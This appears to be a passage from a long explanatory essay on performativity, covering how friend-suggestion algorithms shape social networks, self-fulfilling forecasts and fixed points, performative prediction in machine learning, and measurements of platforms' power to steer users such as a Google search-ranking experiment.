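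Healy finds effective performativity in the websites of the early 2000s. One example is collaborative filtering, which predicts what a person will like from the choices of similar people. If two Amazon customers have given nearly the same ratings to ten books and one of them gives five stars to an eleventh, the site recommends it to the other. Tagging works similarly. Users label photographs or web pages, and the site suggests items from people who label things as they do. On Reddit, readers' votes decide which stories reach the front page. These tools are cognitive prostheses because nobody could compare their own taste with that of a million strangers unaided.

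Whether network theory deserves the credit is less clear. Healy acknowledges that the methods came from computer science, library science and statistics as well as sociology, but replies that economics borrowed its techniques too. Still, no sociologist had a part in Amazon's recommendations comparable to that of Fischer Black, who sold his price sheets to traders himself.

PageRank, the method behind Google's early success, has a closer connection to sociology, and Healy considers it as plausible a Barnesian case as the options formula. It scores a web page by the links it receives, and a link counts for more if it comes from a page with a high score. A link from a national newspaper therefore raises a bakery's score more than a link from a blog that few sites link to. Network analysts already used nearly the same calculation to measure a person's standing in a group, and Google's patent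 cites some of their work. Once site owners knew roughly how the ranking worked, they looked for links that would raise their position, and an industry developed to help them. Healy compares its methods to those of traders looking for mispriced options.

The comparison with spreading is misleading in one respect. A spreader who sold an overpriced call moved its price towards the formula's value, whereas the bakery that pays for 500 links from empty websites raises its score but makes links a worse guide to reputation, which PageRank uses them to measure. Google repeatedly changed its method to defeat such tricks. They are more like the gaming of credit ratings than like spreading, so this part of the story looks more like counterperformativity.

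### How a suggestion closes a triangle

Healy's simpler example is Facebook's list of "people you may know". According to network theory, if Ana is close to both Ben and Carla, then Ben and Carla probably know each other, and the three ties form a triangle. Sociologists call this tendency triadic closure. If Ben and Carla have no tie, the three are a "forbidden triad", which should be rare according to the theory.

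Suppose Ana has four friends on the site: Ben, Carla, Dev and Ella. They form six pairs, two of which are already connected. The clustering coefficient, a standard measure of closure, is the share of such pairs that have a tie, so Ana's is 33 per cent. The software suggests to each user the friends of friends with whom that user has the most friends in common. It suggests Carla to Ben and Ella to Dev, and both pairs agree to connect. Four of the six pairs now have ties, so Ana's coefficient rises to 67 per cent. If Ben and Carla have three friends in common, their new tie closes three triangles.

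Healy imagines a "complacent analyst" who then downloads the data, finds plenty of triangles, and is more confident in the theory because the data set is large. But the software had already used the theory to decide whom to suggest, much as Chicago traders had used the formula to correct prices before Rubinstein tested it.

The significance of the new triangle depends on Ben and Carla's relationship outside Facebook. They may have been old friends who hadn't connected on the site, in which case the suggestion only made Facebook's records more complete. If the suggestion led them to meet and become friends, the theory came to describe their social lives better. If they accepted it but never spoke, the theory fit Facebook's records better but not their social lives.

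*The Engineers of Human Sociality* (2011), a blog post about an early draft of Healy's article, argues that network theories are easier to perform than financial ones. A financial theory has to produce an arrangement that no trader can gain by abandoning, whereas the people who run a social network can write their theory into the code. If the code suggests friends of friends, the site's records will be full of triangles, even if such people have no special tendency to become friends. This must have some limit, because users can ignore suggestions, and software that matched people by shoe size would probably achieve little. But nobody makes money by exposing a bad friend suggestion, as traders could by exposing a bad option price.

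### What changed when the suggestions began

Facebook introduced friend suggestions on 26 March 2008, and Malik and Pfeffer, in *Identifying Platform Effects in Social Media Data*, measured the effect among users in New Orleans. They fitted separate curves to the days before and after the launch and compared them at the launch date. Users had been adding about 314 ties a day, and the number jumped by between 201 and 319, depending on how heavily Malik and Pfeffer smoothed the data. Each new tie had closed about six triangles on average, and this rose by 3.85, or about 64 per cent. The data cover only about half the users in that network, and the method assumes that nothing else changed at the same time, but a jump this large on a known date is hard to explain any other way.

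Malik and Pfeffer also cite an earlier analysis of the same data, which found that users could have made about 60 per cent of the extra ties more than six months earlier. Some of these ties were probably between old friends whom the software reminded of each other, so the rise in triangles overstates how much people's friendships changed.

Twitter launched a similar feature, "Who to Follow", in July 2010. *The Effect of Recommendations on Network Structure* (Su, Sharma and Goel, 2016) compared the four weeks before the launch with the four weeks after. New ties rose from 7.7 million to 9.5 million a day. The share that closed at least one triangle rose only from an already high 72 per cent to 75 per cent, but the median number of triangles each tie closed rose from five to seven.

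The same study contains a second case of a network moving towards a theory, although Su and colleagues don't describe it that way. In the preferential attachment model, people gain new ties in proportion to those they already have, so every user's following should grow by the same percentage. On Twitter before the launch, however, users with over a million followers gained about 0.1 per cent a day, while those with between 100 and 1,000 gained about 0.3 per cent. The software suggested people roughly in proportion to their follower counts, and later data showed that users were much more likely to accept a suggestion if the person was very popular. After the launch, daily gains rose by about 50 per cent for users with at least 100,000 followers, but by only about 15 per cent for most others. Growth rates were still unequal, but closer to the model's prediction.

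Suggestions do not favour popular users on every platform. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations*, mention a study of Flickr and Tumblr in which suggested ties were more diverse, and less biased towards popular users, than ties people formed on their own. They also describe an experiment on an internal IBM network, where people accepted friend-of-friend suggestions more often than any other kind but interacted least with the contacts they gained that way. Ben and Carla may likewise have clicked on the suggestion and never spoken.

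Healy expected friend suggestions to increase homophily, the tendency of people to have ties with others like themselves, but in the IBM experiment the suggestions reduced it. He also thought developers might find a network of similar people dull and recommend something different. If they did so because they knew the theory of homophily, this would be deliberate counterperformativity.

Zhang and colleagues simulated a growing network to study what happens over a longer period. New members met some strangers and then some of those strangers' friends, and for part of the time software also suggested friends of friends. At first the suggestions could make the number of ties per person more equal, but in the long run they made it much less equal. Some effects lasted after the suggestions stopped, because new members kept meeting people through ties the software had helped to create. These results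 depend on the simulation's assumptions, but they are a reason not to treat the effect seen in four weeks of Twitter data as final.

A tool can also reshape a network without using network theory. In June 2024, the social network Bluesky introduced "starter packs", which are lists of up to 150 accounts that a user can follow with one click. Bluesky's users choose the accounts on these lists themselves. Balduf, Sokoto and colleagues report in *Bootstrapping Social Networks* (2025) that starter packs had produced about 20 per cent of all the network's ties by the end of 2024, and up to 43 per cent of new ties a day at their peak.

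### Is the tendency real?

A network theorist could reply that friends of friends do tend to connect, and that the software only helps them. Mohsen Mosleh, Dean Eckles and David Rand tested this on X, formerly Twitter, in *Tendencies toward triadic closure*. According to MIT Sloan's *The invisible handshake* (2025), the researchers created realistic accounts and got some ordinary users to follow them. They used these accounts to follow those users' followers, and counted how many followed back. Some of these followers could see on the new account's profile that someone they followed already followed it. For others, the researchers had first removed that tie.

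A visible mutual contact made people 35 per cent more likely to follow back. Mutual contacts therefore do encourage new ties, at least on X, but much less than earlier observational studies would suggest. Shared interests and repeated meetings probably account for some of the difference. Even this experiment measured how people respond to a platform feature, since participants knew about the mutual contact only because X displayed it.

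Randomised experiments also let analysts study networks that platforms have shaped. The sociologist Mark Granovetter argued in 1973 that people often hear about jobs through acquaintances rather than close friends. Rajkumar, Saint-Jacques and colleagues (2022) tested his theory in *A causal test of the strength of weak ties*, using data from LinkedIn, which had randomly varied how many close and distant contacts it suggested to members. Suggestions of distant contacts did more to spread job opportunities than suggestions of close ones. LinkedIn's software had shaped the network, but because it had done so at random, the researchers could separate its effect from members' own choices.

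### Hogan on what counts as a tie

Bernie Hogan, a network researcher at Oxford, worries that the success of network analysis has hidden its effects on communication. In *To construct or to reveal?* (2025), he cites a 1977 article in which Rolf Wigand listed the requirements of a network study: a definition of the social system, a type of tie, a set of respondents, their contacts and the strength of each link. Hogan points out that a social media platform has the same elements. It gives people profiles, records their contacts and uses likes and shares to estimate how close they are. Each platform also defines a tie in its own way. Facebook friends must both agree to connect, whereas anyone can follow a stranger on X.

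The striking resemblance doesn't show that platform designers learned from network researchers, since an address book and a phone bill together contain most of the same elements. Hogan is more persuasive about the difference between a recorded tie and what people think of each other. A customer and a shop assistant may chat every day for years without becoming friends, and a system that measured closeness by the number of conversations would wrongly treat them as close. If it then used that measure to decide whose news each person saw, the mistake would affect what they talked about next.

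Hogan extends the argument to pictures. A well-known 2005 map of American political blogs shows a red cluster and a blue one with few links between them. He suspects that such images reinforce the idea of two separate camps, but accepts that nobody yet knows how much classifying people into networks has worsened polarisation.

### The same standard of proof

Healy concludes that the evidence for the performativity of networks is about as good as the evidence for finance, and leaves open whether this helps the thesis. The similarity may show that the process MacKenzie found in Chicago is general. But if a list of suggested friends can meet the same standard of proof as MacKenzie's best case, the standard may be too low.

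The later studies make the case for networks stronger than the case for finance in one way. Facebook and Twitter introduced their suggestions at known dates and had records of ties from before and after, whereas Chicago traders adopted the option-pricing formula gradually while much else was changing. But recorded ties are only a proxy for friendships, while option prices are what the formula describes. There is therefore much better evidence that suggestions changed the records than that they changed people's friendships.

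Healy also thinks that the two theories encourage different behaviour. The options formula helped traders pursue their own profit, and the early networking guides also treated contacts as a way to get ahead. The later websites relied more on generalised reciprocity, in which people help others without expecting a return from the same person. For example, someone who labels photographs for strangers to find also benefits from the labels that other strangers have added. Healy suggests that in this respect the performativity of networks might work against that of economics.

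On Twitter, the share of new ties that users returned fell slightly after the suggestions began, from 38 to 36 per cent. That is not strong evidence against Healy, because generalised reciprocity doesn't require two people to follow each other. A more serious difficulty is that the largest platforms now depend less on ties between friends. SpaceDaily reported an American court's finding that people spend only 17 per cent of their time on Facebook, and 7 per cent on Instagram, looking at content from friends. They mostly watch short videos chosen by an algorithm.

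## When a prediction that changes its outcome can still be right

A platform that recommends a video is predicting that the user will like it, and the recommendation makes the user more likely to watch. A traffic app can make its own prediction false. If it tells thousands of drivers that a road is clear, they fill the road. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) discuss both examples in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the mathematics of such feedback. They trace the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasting was impossible because any forecast with enough authority would change what people did and so invalidate itself.

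Morgenstern was right that a public forecast can change its own outcome, but it may still match the outcome it helps to cause.

### Forecasts that come true

In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished a private prediction, which the forecaster keeps secret, from a public one, which people can react to. They asked whether a public prediction of prices could be correct despite the reaction. Herbert Simon asked the same question about election forecasts in a paper published that year.

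Suppose a polling firm forecasts the share of the vote, p, that a candidate will win. Some voters like to back a winner, which Simon called the bandwagon effect, so the candidate's actual share depends on the forecast:

f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p

If the firm publishes 40 per cent, the candidate gets 50. If it publishes 80 per cent, she gets 70. The forecast comes true only if f(p) = p, which happens at 60 per cent. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point. The forecast of 60 per cent is correct even though it influences the voters, who would have given the candidate a different result if the firm had published another number.

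A correct forecast exists for any continuous function f whose values stay between 0 and 1. The graph of f fits inside a square, with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side. The forecast is correct wherever the curve meets the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The curve cannot start below the diagonal at the left edge or end above it at the right edge, so an unbroken curve must meet the diagonal somewhere. Simon, like Grunberg and Modigliani, used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this result to several quantities at once.

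The argument also covers voters who favour the underdog. If f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p, a higher forecast reduces the candidate's vote, but a forecast of 60 per cent is still correct.

There may be no correct prediction if a small change in the forecast can cause a jump in the outcome. Suppose a regulator rescues any troubled bank if an analyst puts its chance of failure at 50 per cent or more, and lets the others fail. A troubled bank is then certain to fail if the forecast is 49 per cent and certain to survive if it is 50 per cent, so no forecast the analyst publishes can match the outcome.

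Critics objected that votes come in whole numbers, so an election result can't change continuously. This is true but hardly matters in a large electorate. If the voters' reaction is otherwise continuous, rounding makes the forecast wrong by at most half a vote. Some philosophers had also used self-defeating predictions to argue that social research differs fundamentally from physics, according to *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem*, an attempt to refute Simon.

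### Finding the right forecast

Finding the correct forecast is harder than proving that one exists. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know the whole function, including how far people will believe the forecast. If voters gave the poll half as much weight, so that f(p) = 0.3 + 0.25p, the correct forecast would be 40 per cent. If a firm still published 60 per cent, the candidate would get 45 per cent.

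*On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) extends the question from a single market to a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. Jordan found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

A forecaster who doesn't know the function might still reach the fixed point by trial and error. Suppose the polling firm covers a series of similar elections and always publishes the previous result as its next forecast. If it starts at 40 per cent, the results are 50, 55, 57.5 and 58.75 per cent. The distance from 60 halves each time because the slope of the line is one half.

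With a slope above 1, the same method leads away from the fixed point. Consider Merton's bank run, and let p be the share of depositors that a newspaper expects to withdraw their money. Suppose the share who do so is

f(p) = 1.5p − 0.3

with the line flattening out at 0 and 1, because a share cannot be less than nobody or more than everybody. The fixed point is again 60 per cent. But if the newspaper starts at 62 per cent and keeps publishing the latest figure, withdrawals rise to 63, 64.5 and 66.75 per cent, and eventually everyone withdraws. If it starts at 58 per cent, they fall to 57, 55.5 and 53.25 per cent, and eventually nobody does. Portfolio insurance could make share prices unstable in the same way, when each round of selling caused a larger one. With a negative slope steeper than −1, the forecasts swing from one side of the fixed point to the other, and the swings grow.

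The bank example has two other fixed points, at 0 and 100 per cent. A newspaper that knew the function could therefore correctly predict either that nobody would withdraw or that everybody would. The 1954 theorem is no reason to prefer the forecast that saves the bank.

Palacio-Vera's model separates "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, and drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits. He finds that Grunberg and Modigliani's results hold only if a significant proportion of the group are hermits. If nearly everyone is a tracker and people fully believe the forecast, a correct public prediction is possible even when a correct private one is not.

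Later economists built the feedback into their theories. John Muth's 1961 rational expectations hypothesis assumes that people's expectations already match, on average, the predictions of the economist's model, so the model stays correct when people learn of it. In what is now called the Lucas critique, published in 1976, Robert Lucas warned that a statistical relationship estimated under one government policy may not hold under another, because people adjust their behaviour to the new policy.

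### Models that learn from data they have changed

The standard theory of machine learning assumes that a model's predictions have no effect on the data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) dropped this assumption and gave the field its name. In its example, a bank judges an applicant likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Engineers usually see such effects as "distribution shift", meaning that new data no longer resemble the data the model learned from. They usually retrain the model on the new data, and the retrained model then changes the data again.

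To describe this loop, Perdomo and colleagues introduced the distribution map, D(θ). Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and D(θ) is the distribution of data that would result from deploying the model with those parameters. A loss function, ℓ(z; θ), measures how badly the model does on a single case z, for example by squaring the difference between the prediction and the outcome. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

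PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θ)

The parameters appear twice in this formula because they determine both the predictions and the data, so a model can be the best in two ways.

A performatively stable model is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces, so a bank that retrains it on those data gets the same model back. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of any model. The bank can check for stability by testing every rival on the data the current model produced, but to check for optimality it would have to deploy each rival and test it on the data that results.

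Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain how prediction with machine-learning models differs from the problem Grunberg and Modigliani studied in 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani considered one forecast about a whole market, whereas a machine-learning model makes a separate prediction for each person. The model can also change what people put on their loan applications, as well as whether they repay. Even if its predictions are kept private, it may be unable to predict perfectly, so a model that fits its data as well as possible may still make errors that a different model, with different data, would avoid.

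### Three models for one bank

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a biased coin, but a loan works equally well. Suppose some applicants have a steady job (x = 1) and others do not (x = −1). The probability that an applicant repays is

1/2 + (μ + εθ)x

and the bank's model predicts

1/2 + θx

A bank uses a model to predict who will repay a loan. It offers better terms to people it expects to repay, which helps them repay, and worse terms to the rest. Let μ be the difference a steady job would make to repayment without the model, θ the difference the model predicts, and ε the strength of this feedback. Suppose μ is 0.2, ε is 0.25, and the model's loss is its squared error.

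Before the bank uses a model, 70 per cent of applicants with a steady job repay, as do 30 per cent of those without one. A model fitted to these data without accounting for feedback has θ = 0.2 and predicts exactly these rates. But once the bank uses it, the rates become 75 and 25 per cent.

The bank retrains and gets θ = 0.25, which raises the repayment rate among applicants with a steady job to 76.25 per cent. Retraining again gives θ = 0.2625. Each round closes three quarters of the remaining distance to the stable value, μ/(1 − ε), which is about 0.267. At that value, the model predicts that 76.7 per cent of applicants with a steady job will repay, and 76.7 per cent do.

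The optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε), or 0.4. With this value, the model predicts that 90 per cent of applicants with a steady job will repay, but only 80 per cent do. For those without one, it predicts 10 per cent, and 20 per cent repay. Even so, its average squared error is 0.170, lower than the 0.179 for the stable model and the 0.190 for the model that ignores feedback.

The average squared error is the sum of two parts. One is the square of the gap between the predicted and the true probability. The other is q(1 − q), the uncertainty that remains even if the bank knows the true probability q. The stable model has no gap, so its whole loss is 0.767 × 0.233, or 0.179. The optimal model's predictions are exaggerated by 0.1, which adds 0.01 to its loss, but they also make the outcomes more certain, which reduces the remaining uncertainty to 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. Its total loss is therefore 0.17,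 lower than the stable model's.

A comment on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a post on an AI safety research website, describes the same two pressures on any forecaster who is scored for accuracy. The commenter suggests that these pressures may also explain why people are overconfident. If confidence helps someone succeed, they do best by being more confident than the facts justify.

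Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the two ways of reducing loss *learning* and *steering*. A bank learns when it fits existing data better, and steers when it changes the data so that prediction is easier. Suppose the bank is using the stable model and tests the optimal one on its current records. The optimal model's loss is 0.197, so the bank would reject it. The loss falls to 0.170 only after the bank deploys the model and repayment rates change. How far a firm can steer people depends on its performative power.

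Steering also has a drawback that the loss function doesn't measure. The optimal model is optimal only in that the bank's predictions have the lowest average error. Under it, applicants without a steady job repay 20 per cent of the time, compared with 23.3 per cent under the stable model, because the bank treats them as worse risks.

### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges on a stable model if people do not react too strongly. Their condition involves three quantities.

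The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data can move when the parameters move by one unit. They measure this with the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into another if one thinks of probability as piles of earth. The strong convexity, γ, describes the shape of the loss. If one plots the loss against the parameters, it curves upwards at least as sharply as a bowl with curvature γ. The smoothness, β, limits how much the slope of the bowl can change when the data move by one unit. Retraining converges on a single stable model, from any starting point, if

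ε < γ/β

To see why, suppose two banks' models differ by one unit. Their data differ by at most ε, so the slopes of their loss functions differ by at most βε. Retraining moves each bank's model to the lowest point of its loss function. Since each loss function curves by at least γ, the retrained models are at most βε/γ apart. If βε/γ is one half, ten rounds of retraining shrink the distance between the models to less than a thousandth of what it was.

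The polling firm is a special case in which the model is a single number, p. If the loss is half the squared error, β and γ are both 1, and the sensitivity is the slope of f. The condition is then that the slope must be less than 1, as it was in the election example but not in the bank run.

Retraining can fail if any of the conditions is missing. The analyst whose forecasts trigger bank rescues has no limit on sensitivity, because a tiny change in her forecast around 50 per cent reverses the outcome. If she always publishes the latest result, her forecasts alternate between 0 and 100 per cent for ever. Perdomo and colleagues give the same pattern as an example of a problem with no stable model. Real decisions often have such cutoffs. For example, schools may give extra help only to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a set level.

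*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the feedback is slightly too strong for the theorem, a stable model may still exist, but finding a close approximation to one is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player in a game gains by departing alone. Researchers know of no efficient way to find one in every game. The paper also proves that some of these problems would take an exponential number of retrainings, no matter how the firm chose which model to deploy next. Palacio-Vera's complaint about the 1954 theorem applies here too, because a stable model can exist without anyone being able to find it.

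Farina and Perdomo (2026) avoid this problem in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* by letting the firm choose at random among several models instead of requiring a single one. Their result applies to any "no-regret" algorithm, one whose average loss eventually becomes no worse than that of the best single model chosen with hindsight. If the firm picks at random from all the models such an algorithm has produced, the mixture is close to stable, and gets closer the longer the algorithm runs. They prove this without assuming anything about how people respond.

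The analyst can use this method by publishing the average of all past outcomes instead of the latest one. If the first bank fails, her forecasts for the next seven are 100, 50, 33, 50, 40, 50 and 43 per cent. The forecasts approach 50 per cent, and about half the banks fail. Over a long record, no single forecast used every time would have done noticeably better on those outcomes.

### A stable model can be the worst one

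Perdomo and colleagues also showed that stable and optimal models must be close together when feedback is weak, provided the loss does not depend too strongly on the data. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) argue in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that this guarantee is often of little use, because the distance it allows can be so large that it rules nothing out. They also construct a problem in which the only stable model has the highest performative risk of any model.

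Suppose a theatre decides how much opera to stage, from θ = 0 (none) to θ = 1 (as much as it can). The public's interest in opera, z, is 0.8θ, because people come to like what they have a chance to see. The theatre earns θz from opera and spends θ²/2 on it. If the manager treats z as fixed, the best choice is θ = z.

The theatre starts with a full programme of opera. Interest is 0.8, so the manager cuts opera to 0.8. Interest then falls to 0.64, and the manager cuts again. Each decision is correct for the latest figures, and the process converges on no opera. But once the public's reaction is included, the theatre's profit is 0.8θ² − 0.5θ², or 0.3θ², where θ is the amount of opera. Profit falls from its maximum of 0.30 to 0.19 after the first cut and 0.12 after the second, and it approaches its minimum of zero as the cuts continue.

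In this example β and γ are both 1, so retraining converges whenever the sensitivity is below 1. But the stable choice is the worst one whenever the sensitivity is above one half. Miller and colleagues show more generally that when the sensitivity is below half the convergence threshold, and the data's response meets a further condition, the performative risk is bowl-shaped, so a firm can look for the lowest point by ordinary methods.

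They compare a stable model to an echo chamber, where people hear nothing that challenges their views. They propose that the firm estimate how the data change under different models and account for this when choosing one. The theatre's manager would need to try different amounts of opera to learn that interest follows supply. This takes more information than retraining does. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that a firm can check whether a model is stable with data from that model alone, but to check whether it is optimal, the firm must know how every other model would perform on the data that model would produce.

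*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) applies these ideas to the original question. Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani had proved that a correct forecast exists if the outcome responds continuously to the forecast. Perdomo proved that a forecaster who can choose at random between forecasts can always find an accurate one efficiently, even if the response jumps. "Accurate" here means calibrated, so that of the events she gives a 70 per cent chance, about 70 per cent happen. The forecasts can also be calibrated within many groups of people at once. The result covers predictions that change outcomes but not people's features.

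He then shows that such forecasts may be worthless. Suppose the true chance of an event is one percentage point higher than the published chance when the published chance is 50 per cent or less, and one point lower when it is above 50 per cent. No single forecast is exactly right. But if a forecaster chooses at random between 50 per cent and a number just above it, the event will happen half the time, as she predicted. Her average squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible in this problem. If she always published 0, the event would happen 1 per cent of the time and her error would be 0.01.

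A forecast of 100 per cent would also have an error of 0.01, because the event would then happen 99 per cent of the time. If the event is a pupil dropping out of school, one of these forecasts is much better than the other, but their squared errors are equal. Perdomo notes that a forecaster can choose a loss function that favours good outcomes as well as accurate predictions. Someone then has to decide which outcomes are good, since neither calibration nor stability determines that.

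### How this differs from the options market

Chicago traders moved option prices towards those given by a fixed formula by arbitraging between options with different implied volatilities. Retraining also moves the model towards the data. After the 1987 crash, options traders did something similar to retraining by entering a different volatility for each strike price so that the formula matched the market.

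A good fit is therefore weaker evidence of Barnesian performativity in machine learning than it was in Chicago. When the bank fitted its first model, it predicted that 70 per cent of applicants with a steady job would repay, and 70 per cent did. Using the model encouraged repayment and raised the rate to 75 per cent. By MacKenzie's definition this was slight counterperformativity, because the world became less like the model. The bank later closed the gap by changing the model. To tell these effects apart, a researcher would need to keep each version of the model and compare its predictions with data from before and after its deployment.

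The 1954 function also helps describe the argument about whether another options formula could have lasted. If traders moved prices to whatever value a formula gave, f(p) would equal p, and every forecast would come true. Arbitrage prevents this for badly wrong values, though not always for small errors.

### The case against seeking equilibrium

In *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, De Unánue and Sobrino (2026) object that research on performative prediction treats performativity as a technical problem to solve. They draw on Callon, MacKenzie and fifteen years of government projects, and consider performativity the normal condition of any model that informs decisions. They recommend "continuous institutional engagement, not equilibrium-seeking".

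De Unánue and Sobrino give the example of a prosecutor's office that uses a model to decide which cases to prioritise. The scores affect which witnesses the staff interview and which evidence they analyse, and so which cases become strong enough to pursue. The office's resources and aims may also change, so by the time repeated retraining produced a stable model, the office might want it to do something else. De Unánue and Sobrino would rather ask whether a model improves on what the organisation did before. They cite a project to reduce pretrial detention, whose developers compared their system with the rule that court services already used rather than with a theoretical optimum.

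This is a fair criticism of the original framework, which assumes that a model produces the same data whenever the firm deploys it. Real people remember, so listeners to a music service respond to years of recommendations as well as to this week's. But Farina and Perdomo extend their result to data that depend in any way on the whole history of models. They prove that a no-regret algorithm will still do about as well, over the whole period, as any single unchanging model would have done on the same data. That guarantee holds even if the environment never settles. It is also quite weak, because if the office's aims changed halfway through, perhaps no unchanging model would have done well, and the loss function would be out of date.

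De Unánue and Sobrino use performative stability to answer a different objection, that nobody can evaluate a model whose deployment changes the data. They combine it with constant monitoring and with managers who have the authority to revise the model's objectives.

This seems a better use of the theory than treating equilibrium as the goal. The prosecutor's office can retrain the model on its latest cases and see whether it changes. If it keeps changing, either the feedback is strong or something else in the office's work has shifted, and the staff should find out which. If it stays the same, they still need to compare the results with their earlier practice. The theatre's manager would have found nothing to correct in the final programme, and would have seen the mistake only by looking back at the first season's accounts.

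## What has been measured in machine learning

A firm can steer people only as far as they respond to its predictions, and researchers have begun to measure how far that is. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, defined a quantity for this purpose. An investigator chooses a group of people, something to record about each of them, and a set of changes the firm could make to its algorithm. For each change, the investigator works out how far each person's data would move and takes the average. The firm's performative power is the largest of these averages:

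P = the maximum, over possible changes f, of the average distance between z(u) and z_f(u)

Here z(u) is person u's data under the current algorithm, and z_f(u) is what the data would be after change f.

Suppose a video site could change its recommendations so that half its viewers watched 20 minutes more cookery a day and the other half 20 minutes less. Total viewing would stay the same, but the average change per viewer, in either direction, would be 20 minutes, so the site's power over cookery viewing is at least 20 minutes. It may be greater, because some other change to the recommendations might have a larger effect. The measure is practical because the effect of any single change sets a lower limit on the firm's power.

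Hardt and colleagues proposed performative power with competition law in mind. Regulators usually start by defining a market and then look at prices or market shares. This is hard to do for a free service that deals with viewers, video makers and advertisers at once. Measuring performative power doesn't require defining the market. But they warn that power is not the same as harm. For example, a site that moved everyone from conspiracy videos to cooking videos would also have a lot of power.

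### One place up the page

They applied the definition to a result from a 2015 study of search page advertisements by Sridhar Narayanan and Kirthi Kalyanam. Advertisements at the top of a page get more clicks, but this may be partly because they are better advertisements. Narayanan and Kalyanam therefore used a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above a cutoff with cases just below it. An advertisement that barely won the first slot should be much like one that barely missed it, so any difference in clicks is probably due to the slot.

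Advertisements in the second slot averaged 0.02326 clicks per view. Moving an advertisement to the first slot added 0.0048 clicks per view, an increase of about 21 per cent.

A search firm ranks advertisements by score, and a small change to the scores could swap the top two in every search. If the advertisements one person sees don't affect what anyone else clicks on, the effect on everybody is the average of the effects on each person, and the firm's performative power is at least 0.0048 clicks per view. The assumption seems safe for a few swaps. But if the firm swapped the top two in every search, advertisers would probably change their bids, and the calculation leaves this out.

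In MacKenzie's terms this is effective performativity, because the ranking affects what people click on. The figure does not show whether the ranking also makes the firm's predictions more accurate.

### Rearranging Google

*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) takes its title from MacKenzie's book. It studies search engines, which steer people towards some websites and away from others.

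Their experiment grew out of a legal case. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service. Google had moved rival services down its search results, often by several places, and displayed its own in an eye-catching box. The European Court of Justice upheld the ruling in 2024. The dispute was partly about how many clicks a website loses when Google moves it down.

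Mendler-Dünner and colleagues measured this without Google's help. They wrote a browser extension that rearranged the results page before the user saw it, which took about 40 milliseconds. For each search, the extension randomly left the page alone or made one of six changes, such as swapping the first two results or hiding the advertisements. It never added anything to the page. Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 people used it and made 56,971 clicks. The analysis covered 45,625 of these, leaving out each person's first four days, when people might still have been conscious of taking part.

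On Google, the top result got 43 per cent of clicks in its usual place. Its share fell by 19 percentage points when the extension swapped it with the second result, and by 27 points, well over half, when the extension swapped it with the third.

Advertisements and shopping boxes also reduced clicks on the top result. On pages where Google would normally show a shopping box, the top result lost 44 per cent of its clicks when the box and advertisements were both shown. The loss rose to 66 per cent when the result was also moved down one place. The 66 per cent figure is less certain than the others because only 3.2 per cent of the recorded events involved such pages.

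To connect these results to the legal case, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues imagine a price-comparison site that gets 80 per cent of its visitors from Google. They suppose that 70 per cent of those visitors arrive when the site is among the top two results, and that rearranging the page would reduce those clicks by about 53 per cent, a little less than the 66 per cent they measured for the top result. Google could then redirect about 30 per cent of all the site's visitors (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53). The 80 per cent is close to a figure in the Commission's decision, but the 70 per cent is only an assumption.

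The extension chose the arrangements at random, so the lost clicks are hard to explain by anything except position. The researchers recruited the participants personally or by email, so it is less clear how well the numbers apply to other people. The Commission had reported a loss of similar size in Britain for a drop of two places, which is some reassurance. The effect seemed larger on Bing, but only about 600 of the searches were made there.

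The experiment also contains some evidence of Barnesian performativity. A ranking amounts to a prediction that people will click most often on the first result. In every order the researchers tried, whichever result came first got the most clicks on average. If Google had put its second-best result first, the click data would have seemed to confirm the choice, and a firm that learned only from those data might never have corrected it.

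Google's usual first result got more clicks at the top than the second or third result did when placed there, so the ranking reflected a real difference in what people wanted. Healy's view of the options formula as a discovery that also changed the market fits this case well. Unlike the options market, however, the search page has no arbitrage to correct a mistaken order.

Users would probably object eventually if a ranking were bad enough. People click on the first result partly because it is usually good, and they might stop if a search engine put bad results at the top of the page for months. An earlier experiment on Bing, part of the Commission's investigation, ended after a week because of how users reacted to the worse results. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues kept their changes small to avoid such a reaction, so they measured how far a search engine can steer people who still trust it.

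### A forecast that harms patients and looks better for it

Withholding treatment from a patient may be irreversible, unlike clicking on a bad link. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works on performative prediction, gives two hospital examples. If a model predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors may stop life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. If a model predicts that a patient will soon be back in hospital, staff may arrange follow-up care that prevents it. Someone who judged the models only by accuracy would prefer the first.

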